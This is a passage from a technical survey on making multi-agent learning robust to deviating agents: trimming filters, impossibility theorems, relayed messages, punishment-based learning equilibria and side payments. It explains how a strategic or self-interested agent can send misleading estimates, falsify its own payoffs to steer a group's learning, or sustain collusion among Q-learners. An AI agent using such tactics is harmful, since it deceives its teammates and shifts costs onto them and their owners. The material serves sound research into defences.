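Suppose the team in the example is in state 1, where $f=(1,1)$, and the step size is $\alpha_t = 0.1$. The cooperative agents hold the parameters (2, −4), so they estimate −2. The agent whose reward is −1 has an error of 1, so it adds 0.1 to both parameters and sends (2.1, −3.9). The projection recovers the correct error, $(0.1+0.1)/(0.1\times 2)=1$. For the attacker's message, it gives $(3-6)/(0.1\times 2)=-15$. The three honest agents' errors are −1, 0 and 1, so the receiver discards the −15. The attacker can still choose a less extreme number, but it can no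 longer push one parameter up and the other down in the same step.

The network has to be $(2H+1)$-robust however many parameters there are. Figura and colleagues prove that, under this condition and the earlier assumption that the deviating agents' policies settle down, the estimates converge to a neighbourhood of the correct values, and the policies to a neighbourhood of a local optimum for the cooperative agents. They can't prove exact convergence because trimming gives some agents' rewards more weight than others'. The neighbourhood grows with the differences between the agents' rewards. Lee and Panagou note that its size is generally hard to work out, so an operator can't calculate in advance how much performance a filtered team will lose.

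The proof doesn't cover neural networks, where each agent learns its own features. With neural networks, the agents use the projection only for the last layer and trim the other layers one parameter at a time, so those layers may still have the weakness that the projection was meant to remove.

### Five agents on a grid

Figura and colleagues tested the neural-network version on the navigation task from their attack study, again with five agents. They trained the agents for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps each and averaged the results over five random seeds.

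| Deviating agent | What it sends | Cooperative agents with $H=0$ | Cooperative agents with $H=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing false | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Greedy | Estimates it learned from its own rewards alone | Serve the greedy agent's goal | Pursue their own team objective successfully |
| Faulty | The same parameters throughout | Perform poorly | Recover |
| Strategic | Estimates that treat the others' losses as gains | Learn to lower their own returns | Near-optimal |

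The greedy agent is the self-interested agent from the earlier attack. The strategic agent knows the whole problem and keeps a private critic for its own decisions, so it can mislead the others without misleading itself.

These results show that trimming can stop a takeover in practice, including with neural networks. They are weaker evidence that it would stop a determined opponent, because none of the three deviating agents chose its messages to stay just inside the honest range. The task also suits trimming, because all the agents lose points in the same way and by similar amounts. Discarding one agent's estimate therefore changes little, and setting $H=1$ barely reduced performance when everyone cooperated. Trimming could reduce performance more in a team where one member's rewards differ sharply from the others'.

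### What no filter can recover

A better filter could reduce these errors but not always eliminate them. Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, proved two limits that apply to every algorithm. They consider $n$ agents with different private rewards, where up to $f$ of the agents may be Byzantine, and ask whether the honest agents can learn the value of a fixed policy.

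The first theorem is that if $f$ is at least 1, no algorithm can always recover the honest agents' average. Suppose four agents receive constant rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, one of them may be Byzantine, and all four follow the algorithm exactly. The honest average is 3 if agent 1 is Byzantine and 2 if agent 4 is. Agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same estimate, which is wrong in at least one case.

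A less ambitious goal is to find some weighted average of the honest agents' rewards. The second theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight in this average for more than $|\mathcal N| - f$ honest agents, where $|\mathcal N|$ is the number of honest agents.

To see why, suppose agents 1 to 4 have rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 4. If agent 4 is Byzantine, the honest rewards are 1, 2 and 2, and any weighted average lies between 1 and 2. If agent 1 is Byzantine, the honest rewards are 2, 2 and 4, and any weighted average lies between 2 and 4. Agents 2 and 3 can't tell these cases apart, so the only answer that is safe in both is 2. In the first case, the honest agents can reach 2 only by giving agent 1 no weight. They must also answer 2 when all four agents are honest, although the true average is then 2.25.

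Both theorems hold even if every agent can receive messages from every other agent, and whether the agents use a table or a linear model for their estimates. They also cover a realistic kind of self-interest, since an owner whose agent earns 2 could run the prescribed algorithm as though it earned 4. The agent's messages would be identical to those of an honest agent that earned 4, so no test of the messages alone could expose it.

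The arguments come from the theory of distributed optimization, in which each participant has a private cost function and the group looks for the choice that minimizes the average cost. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, proved the same two limits in that setting and showed that an algorithm can reach the second limit when the choice is a single number. In a team of ten that allows for three Byzantine agents, their best algorithm guarantees weight for seven agents if everyone is honest, and for four of the seven honest agents if three are Byzantine. An algorithm that needs fewer resources guarantees weight for only five agents in the first case and two in the second.

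Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, proved a related trade-off. No algorithm can always find the best choice when everybody cooperates and also withstand carefully designed attacks, because an algorithm that gives full weight to everyone who follows the rules must also give it to a participant that follows them with an invented goal. Trimming gives up some accuracy for safety. They also proved that trimming brings the honest agents to a choice within the range of their individual favourites.

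The problem doesn't arise when all honest agents receive the same reward. If each receives 5, every weighted average of their rewards is also 5, so it doesn't matter whose values a filter discards. Figura and colleagues prove that in this case their neighbourhood shrinks to a single point, so the deviating agents can't do harm through their messages. But agents with identical rewards have the least need to share estimates.

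Hairi and colleagues also propose a trimmed algorithm for critics with a single parameter. They prove that the honest agents come to agree, but their shared estimate may never settle. Sundaram and Gharesifard explain that this can happen in optimization when the averaging weights keep switching between two patterns, which can make the group alternate between the choices that suit each pattern. An attacker can cause such switches, because its messages affect which values each agent discards.

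In a test with ten agents, two of them malicious, the algorithm kept estimation errors low under three kinds of attack. With Krum, a rival method in which each agent adopts the received message closest to the others, the honest agents agreed closely on poor estimates. An operator who monitors only how well the agents agree would miss this failure. The agents followed fixed random policies, so the results don't show how much reward a team would save.

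### Checking copies of messages

In 2026, Lee and Panagou published two versions of the relay method mentioned earlier, which recovers the exact result a team would reach without an attack. The impossibility theorems don't apply to it because it assumes that every agent is honest and that the attacker can only corrupt messages in transit. Every agent's rewards therefore count, and the agents don't have to work out whose to exclude.

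Each agent sends its estimates to its neighbours, which pass them on. An agent therefore receives several copies of the same message, directly and through shared neighbours. If the attacker can alter only a few transmissions, there are too few false copies for the agent to mistake them for the true message.

In the actor-critic version, the attacker can corrupt at most $F$ transmissions per step. The designer chooses a number $r$ larger than $2F$, and an agent accepts a message if at least $r-F$ copies match. With $F=1$ and $r=3$, two matching copies are enough, because the attacker can produce only one false copy. Any two agents must have either at least $r$ routes between them or at most $r-2F-1$, which is zero in this example. This ensures that either both agents accept each other's messages or neither does.

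That symmetry matters because the team reaches the correct average only if every agent has equal influence. With trimming, one agent may discard a second agent's estimate while the second keeps the first's, which biases the result even if all the false values are gone. The relayed copies remove both the false values and this bias.

The network condition is easy to check, since the time needed grows only with the cube of the number of agents, but meeting it can require many links. With $F=1$ and ten agents, the hub design needs three hubs and 24 of the 45 possible links. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) describes an earlier version for Q-learning, which needs seven hubs and 42 links because it allows for a stronger attacker that can corrupt $F$ links in both directions in each of the two rounds of messages. The second round also requires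 more communication. An agent with nine neighbours sends nine numbers in the first round and up to 81 in the second.

In a test of the Q-learning version, ten robots learned which pair to assign to each of six tasks while an attacker corrupted one link in each round. The team that used relayed copies found the best pair for every task. A team that used trimming chose the wrong pair for four of the six. The false values were 10,000, while the cost of an assignment was at most 50, so trimming should have removed them easily. It more likely failed because it also removed honest estimates. Only a robot assigned to a task bears a cost for it, so its estimate stands out and the others tend to discard it.

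In the actor-critic test, ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark. Training with relayed copies gave the same rewards as training without an attack, whether one or two transmissions were corrupted per step. Trimming each parameter separately and the projection method of Figura and colleagues both gave visibly lower rewards, even though the network was robust enough for the projection method's guarantee to apply. This attacker added moderate errors to the parameters instead of sending absurd values, so the result qualifies the near-optimal performance on the grid.

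Neither version protects a team from a self-interested member, because its neighbours accurately relay its false estimates. The copies might expose an agent that told different neighbours different things, but a self-interested agent can take over the team's goal without doing that. The exact guarantee is useful against a hacked radio link. If the team's members have different owners, trimming is still the relevant defence against a dishonest owner, despite its errors.

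### Choosing H

$H$ should be at least the number of deviating agents that any one agent could have among its neighbours. The count should be by owner, because an owner who changes the software on one machine can change it on all of them. If one company runs three robots in a shared warehouse, and any other robot may receive messages from all three, $H$ should be at least 3. The smallest team that can meet the robustness condition then has 13 members.

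If $H$ is too low, the protection can fail completely. Suppose two agents send 100 to the honest agents, which hold 2, 4, 6 and 8, and $H$ is still 1. Each honest agent discards one 100 and averages in the other. After one round they hold 24, 29.5, 29.5 and 29.5, and they continue towards 100, just as they would with no filter.

The harm from a high $H$ usually grows more gradually. The agents discard more honest values, so the result depends less on members with unusual rewards. For example, if five honest agents hold the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and $H=2$, the middle agent discards everything it hears and stays at 6, and the others move towards it. The team ends up near its median member, whatever the others stand to gain or lose. If $H$ is too high for the network, the agents may not agree at all. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out that an agent with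 few neighbours may discard every message it receives, even when nobody deviates.

A high $H$ can also give an honest owner less reason to cooperate. If the other agents routinely discard one member's estimates, that member's rewards have little effect on the team's policies, and its owner may do better by training it selfishly.

Before using a filter, the operator can measure how much it reduces the team's performance by training the team twice without any deviating agent, once with $H=0$ and once with the proposed value. On the grid, the difference in performance was close to zero. In the robot-pair task, it would probably be large. If the filter reduces performance more than the attack it is meant to prevent, the operator should look for another defence, such as giving all the agents the same reward or limiting how many machines one owner can connect.

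### Harm through actions

A filter changes only what agents believe. In the irrigation example, it can't stop controller A from drawing a third unit of water. The theorems about filtering don't cover this harm. Hairi and colleagues assume that Byzantine agents take the prescribed actions and lie only in their messages. Figura and colleagues allow any actions but aim only for the best response to them.

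A filter can remove one way for an agent to profit without removing its motive. In the earlier choice between two joint plans, agents 1 and 2 do best under plan Y, and agent 3 does best under plan X. With a working filter, agent 3 could no longer persuade the others that X is better for the team. But plan Y needs agent 3 to do its part, and agent 3 would get only 3 from Y, compared with 12 from X. The others would know that Y was better but could not carry it out without agent 3.

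Filtering estimates also does nothing once training ends, when an owner can still replace its agent's policy.

Figura and colleagues suggest that agents could identify a deviating member by monitoring one another's policies, but don't develop a method. Such monitoring would have to distinguish selfish behaviour from exploration and mistakes. The agents would also need a response that makes the deviation unprofitable, such as withholding help or charging for the resource.

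## Learning rules that no agent gains by leaving

Filters can leave an owner with a motive to deviate. An alternative is to design the learning rule so that owners gain nothing by abandoning it. They then have no reason to replace the software, so no enforcement is needed.

### Making the rule its own best reply

Most research on learning in games asks where a rule leads if everyone follows it. In 2002, Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, asked whether anyone would want to follow it. They treat the choice of learning rule as a move in a larger game between the agents' owners. Rules $\pi$ for agent 1 and $\rho$ for agent 2 form a learning equilibrium if, for every alternative $\pi'$ or $\rho'$ and every game $M$ in some class,

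$$U_1(M,\pi',\rho)\le U_1(M,\pi,\rho) \quad\text{and}\quad U_2(M,\pi,\rho')\le U_2(M,\pi,\rho).$$

Here $U_i$ is agent $i$'s long-run average payoff. The condition has to hold for every game in the class because the agents don't know the payoffs when they start. Brafman and Tennenholtz also require that the agents reach their target payoffs, and that deviating stop benefiting an agent, within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions.

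A learning rule that no agent gains by leaving provably exists for every two-player repeated game in which each agent sees the other's actions and payoffs. If each agent has $k$ actions, the two agents first try all $k^2$ combinations in a fixed order. They then compute a Nash equilibrium of the game they have discovered and play it from then on. If one agent refuses to explore, the other ignores its own payoff and keeps the refusing agent's payoff as low as it can.

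To punish a deviating agent in an unknown game, the punisher assumes that every untried combination of actions gives that agent nothing, and plays to minimize the agent's payoff under this assumption. Either the deviating agent does get little, or the punisher learns a payoff it didn't know. This can happen at most $k^2$ times, so the deviating agent soon can no longer benefit from the punisher's ignorance.

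### How much an agent can gain by leaving

Popular learning rules were not designed with this test in mind. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, measure how badly a rule fails it. Their rationality ratio divides the most an agent can earn by switching from a rule $\pi$ to some other rule $\pi'$ by what it earns if both agents follow $\pi$:

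$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} U_1(\pi',\pi)}{U_1(\pi,\pi)}$$

All payoffs are positive, so the ratio is meaningful. A rule is $c$-rational if the ratio is at most $c$ in every game, and perfectly rational if $c=1$.

Bajaj and colleagues proved that fictitious play isn't $c$-rational for any $c$. Their proof uses a family of games like this one, in which the row player follows fictitious play and the column player considers deviating:

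| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| Bottom | 4, 1 | 3, 1001 | 9, 1000 |

A column player that follows fictitious play never chooses Right, because Middle gives it a higher payoff than Right in both rows. Without Right, Top is always better for the row player, so the two settle on Top and Left, and the column player gets 10. But if the column player chooses Right every time, the row player learns to answer with Bottom, and the column player gets 1,000, which is 100 times as much. Raising the two large payoffs together can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

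The row player gains too, from 6 to 9. The ratio therefore measures an owner's motive to deviate and does not measure harm to the others. The corresponding game for regret matching does involve harm. Regret matching is a no-regret rule that chooses each action with probability proportional to how much more it would have earned, on average, than the actions the agent took.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
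| Top | 500, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 501, 1 | 5, 5 |

Bottom always gives the row player a higher payoff than Top, so two regret matchers settle on Bottom and Right, where each receives 5. If the row player instead keeps choosing Top, the column player learns to choose Left. The row player then receives 500, and the column player's payoff falls to 2. In both games, the deviating agent gives up a better immediate reply to change what the other agent learns.

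In the game where a strategic player earns 14.17 per round by steering a fictitious player, the ratio is 2.36 if the strategic player would have earned 6 under mutual fictitious play. The ratio is only 1.70 in Bajaj and colleagues' simulation of that game, because the two fictitious players settled at the equilibrium that gives 8.33. Their agents first tried all six combinations, and those rounds counted towards the frequencies from which they learned. A rule's ratio can therefore depend on how the agents start, and the worst start gives at least 2.36.

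### Explore, follow, detect, punish

Bajaj and colleagues repair both rules in the same way:

1. The agents try every combination of actions in a fixed order and record both agents' payoffs.
2. They then follow ordinary fictitious play or regret matching.
3. Each agent works out what the rule tells the other to do and compares this with what the other does.
4. If an agent deviates, the other switches permanently to the strategy that minimizes the deviating agent's best possible payoff. This is the deviating agent's minimax payoff.

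If nobody deviates, the agents end up where the ordinary rule would have taken them. The repaired rule is perfectly rational if

$$\min_{a_2}\max_{a_1} r_1(a_1,a_2)\;\le\;U_1(\pi,\pi),$$

where $r_1$ is the payoff of the agent that might deviate. The left side is what that agent would get if the other chose the single most damaging action and it replied as well as it could.

In the steering game, the opponent's most damaging action is L, against which the strategic player can get 6 with U or 5 with D. Against B it could get 15, and against R it could get 8. The condition therefore holds whether the strategic player would have got 6 or 8.33 by following the rule. The opponent can also detect the deviation easily. To keep the opponent on B, the strategic player has to choose U occasionally, although D gives it 15 against B and U only 10. A player following fictitious play would never do that,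 so the opponent can switch to L after the first such move. The strategic player then gets 6 from steering instead of 14.17.

The condition is stricter than necessary, as the opponent in this game shows. At the equilibrium that gives the strategic player 8.33, the opponent gets 7.83 and could get 10 by switching to L without provocation. The condition fails for the opponent because no single action by the strategic player holds it below 9. But the strategic player can hold it to 7.3 by choosing U at random 70% of the time. Any Nash equilibrium gives an agent at least as much as this kind of randomized punishment does, so the threat works whenever the ordinary rule leads to a Nash equilibrium.

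Bajaj and colleagues also simulated three larger games produced by a standard game generator. These are the deviating agent's average payoffs against fictitious play:

| Game | Both follow the rule | One deviates, ordinary rule | One deviates, repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3 | 99.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 34 | 42 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 66 | 72 | 41.4 |

An agent gained by deviating in every game under the ordinary rule and in none under the repaired one. Three more games with regret matching showed the same pattern. The tables don't include the punisher's payoffs, which an operator would also want to know.

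Punishment deters an agent from leaving only if the other agents can push its payoff below what it gets by cooperating, and a cooperative team may be unable to do this. In the irrigation example, B can't affect A's supply, so A's minimax payoff is the 7 an hour it gets by drawing three units, which is more than the 6 it gets under the team objective.

### What the agents have to see

All of this assumes that each agent can observe the other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz showed what happens otherwise with two games that look identical to player 1, which chooses the row:

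| | Game 1, column 1 | Game 1, column 2 | Game 2, column 1 | Game 2, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

The only equilibrium is row 2 and column 2 in game 1, and row 1 and column 1 in game 2. In game 2, player 2 can behave exactly as it would in game 1. Player 1 moves to row 2 because it sees all of player 2's actions but can't tell that player 2 is pretending. Player 2's payoff rises from 9 to 10, while player 1's falls from 6 to 1.

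The private gain is small here only because of the numbers in the table. If the 10 and 11 were 900 and 901, the equilibrium would be the same, and pretending would give the agent 100 times the payoff of honesty. Bajaj and colleagues used games of this kind to prove that, when payoffs are hidden, some classes of games have no rule that is $c$-rational for any $c$, even if every action is visible. Their proof considers rules that lead to each game's equilibrium when both agents follow them.

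The result applies directly to teams that learn by consensus, because those methods are designed to keep rewards private. Brafman and Tennenholtz found an exception for agents that always receive the same payoff as each other. Each agent can explore at random and then repeat the action that gave the best result, without seeing the other agents' actions or payoffs, and no agent can gain by deviating from this rule.

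Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, proved that when agents see only their own actions and payoffs, any rule that aims for the highest total payoff gives some agent, in some game, a reason to leave it. In their proof, an agent runs the rule unchanged but feeds it false payoffs. The rule then maximizes the total of the other agents' true payoffs and this agent's false ones.

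In their example, two agents each get 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation has the highest total, so the rule leads the agents to cooperate. Now suppose agent 1 sets its own software to count 0.8 as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02, and 0.2 as 0.01. The total then appears to be 0.52 if both cooperate and 0.9 if only agent 1 defects, so the group learns the second outcome. Agent 1's actual payoff rises by 0.3 and agent 2's falls by 0.5. Agent 1 does this without sending any messages that could be filtered.

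A simpler version of this manipulation also works against one well-known rule of this type, in which agents are more likely to accept outcomes that give them higher payoffs. If an agent doubles a single parameter, its payoff counts twice in the total that the group maximizes. Shah and Marden conclude that robustness may require agents to communicate or coordinate, since an agent that sees only its own payoffs can't tell who has deviated.

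### Punishing on uncertain evidence

Even when actions are visible, randomness makes a deviation hard to prove. Suppose two robots agree that each will use a shared charger at random half of the time. If one uses it five times in a row, the cause could be greed or chance. The repaired version of regret matching therefore holds each agent's probabilities fixed for a stretch of rounds and compares the observed frequencies with the prescribed ones. With the constants Bajaj and colleagues used, the tenth stretch lasts about 1,000 rounds, and the allowed gap is 10 percentage points. The hundredth lasts about 127,000 rounds, and the allowed gap is one point. A physical system may never run long enough to enforce the rule tightly.

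Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, worked out how such tests affect the incentive to cooperate. The agents play an agreed mix of actions, test one another continually, and switch to punishment for good once a test fails. Let $v$ be an agent's payoff from cooperating, $\bar u$ the most it could ever get in a round, and $\underline u$ its payoff under punishment. If the others spot a deviation at once, cooperation is stable when the discount factor $\beta$ satisfies

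$$\beta \ge \frac{\bar u - v}{\bar u-\underline u}.$$

If detection takes $\tau$ rounds on average, $\beta^\tau$ has to meet a threshold that is slightly higher to allow for false alarms. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.5 per round, punishment is worth 0 and the maximum is 1. A discount factor of 0.5 is then enough if detection is immediate, but it has to be about 0.97 if detection takes 20 rounds. An owner who expects to leave the system soon, or who can reconnect under a new name, may not be that patient.

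A false alarm ends cooperation permanently, although nobody has deviated. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% in a group of ten, each agent's test can have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%. Tests with lower false-alarm rates take longer to detect real deviations, so larger groups need more patient members. Capitaine and colleagues offer two kinds of test. One limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole lifetime of the system but covers only agents that deviate in the same way throughout. The other examines one block of rounds at a time and covers any pattern of deviation, but the overall chance of a false alarm grows with the number of blocks. At a 1% rate per block, it reaches 63% after 100 blocks.

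Punishing can also hurt the punisher. In the steering game it doesn't, because U and L together are an equilibrium that gives the opponent 10. In the warehouse example, robots that refused to help a selfish one with heavy parcels would lose deliveries. Owners who expect those robots to back down can ignore the threat. Capitaine and colleagues avoid this problem by using only Nash equilibria as punishments, which may be milder than the minimax. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) addresses a related problem with learning rules that form an equilibrium and recover after agents fail to follow them for some finite time, so a software fault needn't lead to endless retaliation.

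The problem is harder with more than two agents. Bajaj and colleagues' method extends to any number of agents only if at most one deviates, because several deviators could collude. Exploration also requires many more trials, since six agents with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions, and in a reinforcement learning task the payoffs depend on the state as well. Punishment can also harm agents that didn't deviate, because agents that share an aisle or a power line can rarely make things worse for just one of the others.

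The threat of punishment can also stabilize behaviour that an operator doesn't want. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) studies Q-learners that remember recent rounds. They sustain collusion when the losses from punishment outweigh the gains from deviating, which is the same condition that keeps a team cooperating.

### Paying instead of punishing

Payments can influence agents that punishment can't. In the irrigation example, the third unit of water is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If B pays A 2 an hour to draw only two units, A gets 8 instead of 7 and B gets 4 instead of 3. Any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both better off. The operator could instead charge A 3 for the third unit, which would stop A from taking it at no cost to B. B would prefer this, but A would prefer the payment. Paying one owner not to do harm also gives other owners a reason to threaten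 harm.

The journal version of Brafman and Tennenholtz's paper, *Efficient learning equilibrium* (2004), combines payments with punishment. The agents explore the game, find the joint action with the highest total payoff, and share the benefit through side payments. In the steering game, D and B give the highest total, with 15 for the strategic player and 8 for the opponent. On their own, the two can guarantee themselves 6 and 7.3. If the strategic player pays the opponent 4.15 each round, it gets 10.85 and the opponent gets 12.15, so each ends up 4.85 above what it could guarantee. Both do better than at the equilibrium that gives them 6 and 10. The paper's proof sketch uses a different payment formula, which in some games leaves the receiver worse off than acting alone. The result extends to games with changing states, provided that the agents see one another's actions and payoffs and know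 roughly how long a policy takes to reach its long-run average.

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a side payment in reinforcement learning as an extra reward that depends on what an agent does in each state. In a small experiment in *History Matters* (2026), two Q-learners took turns deciding whether to give up a small reward to give the other a large benefit. Neither ever helped without side payments, but after 5,000 training episodes with them, each paid the other one unit for help and received help every time. A contract obliged the paid agent to help, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would accept the payment without helping.

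*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) lets agents set the incentives themselves. An agent that is doing better than it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that reward, and both agents adjust the rewards they learn from. In a prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim. If the defector gets 0 and the victim −3, after the exchange the defector learns from −3 and the victim from 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does.

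Altmann and colleagues ran simulations with 2 to 12 agents and 20 runs per method. Their method matched or nearly matched the most cooperative alternative in each task. That alternative, which exchanges tokens of a fixed value, mostly failed when the researchers rescaled the rewards during training, but theirs kept working.

However, each agent applies the adjustment to its own reward. Altmann and colleagues consider agents that withhold or falsify messages, and acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation. An owner who cares about the original reward can more simply delete the adjustment and train on that reward. The same is true of any redesigned reward that exists only in an agent's software. In the irrigation example, a designer could make A stop at two units by having it give more than half of its weight to the team average. But A's owner still earns more when A draws three,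 and can set that weight back to zero. A payment in money, electricity or access to a charger changes what the owner receives, so the owner can't undo it by editing the agent.

The broadest comparison of payments with other mechanisms uses language models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models from 2024 and 2025 play four games in which each player does better by defecting, though all would gain if everyone cooperated. The researchers told every model to maximize its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

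| Mechanism | Average payoff | After better-paid models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 0.23 to 0.32 | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation among sufficiently patient players, even if players can abandon any threat that would hurt them to carry out. In practice, payments worked best in a mixed population, and repetition, which relies on punishment, did noticeably worse. The difference almost vanished when more successful models displaced less successful ones. However, the competition was limited to the same six models, none of which had been trained specifically to exploit the others.

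High averages can hide unequal payoffs. Under contracts, one model earned 1.14 on this scale, more than full cooperation would have given it, while another earned 0.45. The models proposed the contracts and voted on them, and a contract took effect only if the players accepted it. This requirement matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues note from earlier theoretical work, payments that each player promises alone don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

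Aligned rewards don't help an agent that can't do the task. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) varied how much weight agents gave to a team reward when gathering useful information lowered an agent's own reward. Going from no weight to full weight raised the team's success rate by 82 percentage points with one model and by 29 with another. With a third model, agents gathered more information but rarely passed it on, and the team never succeeded.

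Setting the right payment also requires knowing what the agents want. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) proves that a central party can use payments to recover the highest total payoff even if it must infer the agents' preferences as it goes. An agent that anticipates this may have a reason to turn down low offers early so that later ones are higher. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) keeps the agents on a reference strategy during the learning period with payments so large that their preferences hardly matter. If an agent can gain at most 1 by deviating and receives 2 for following the reference strategy, following it is always better by at least 1. The operator then pays each agent at least twice what it could earn from the game itself.
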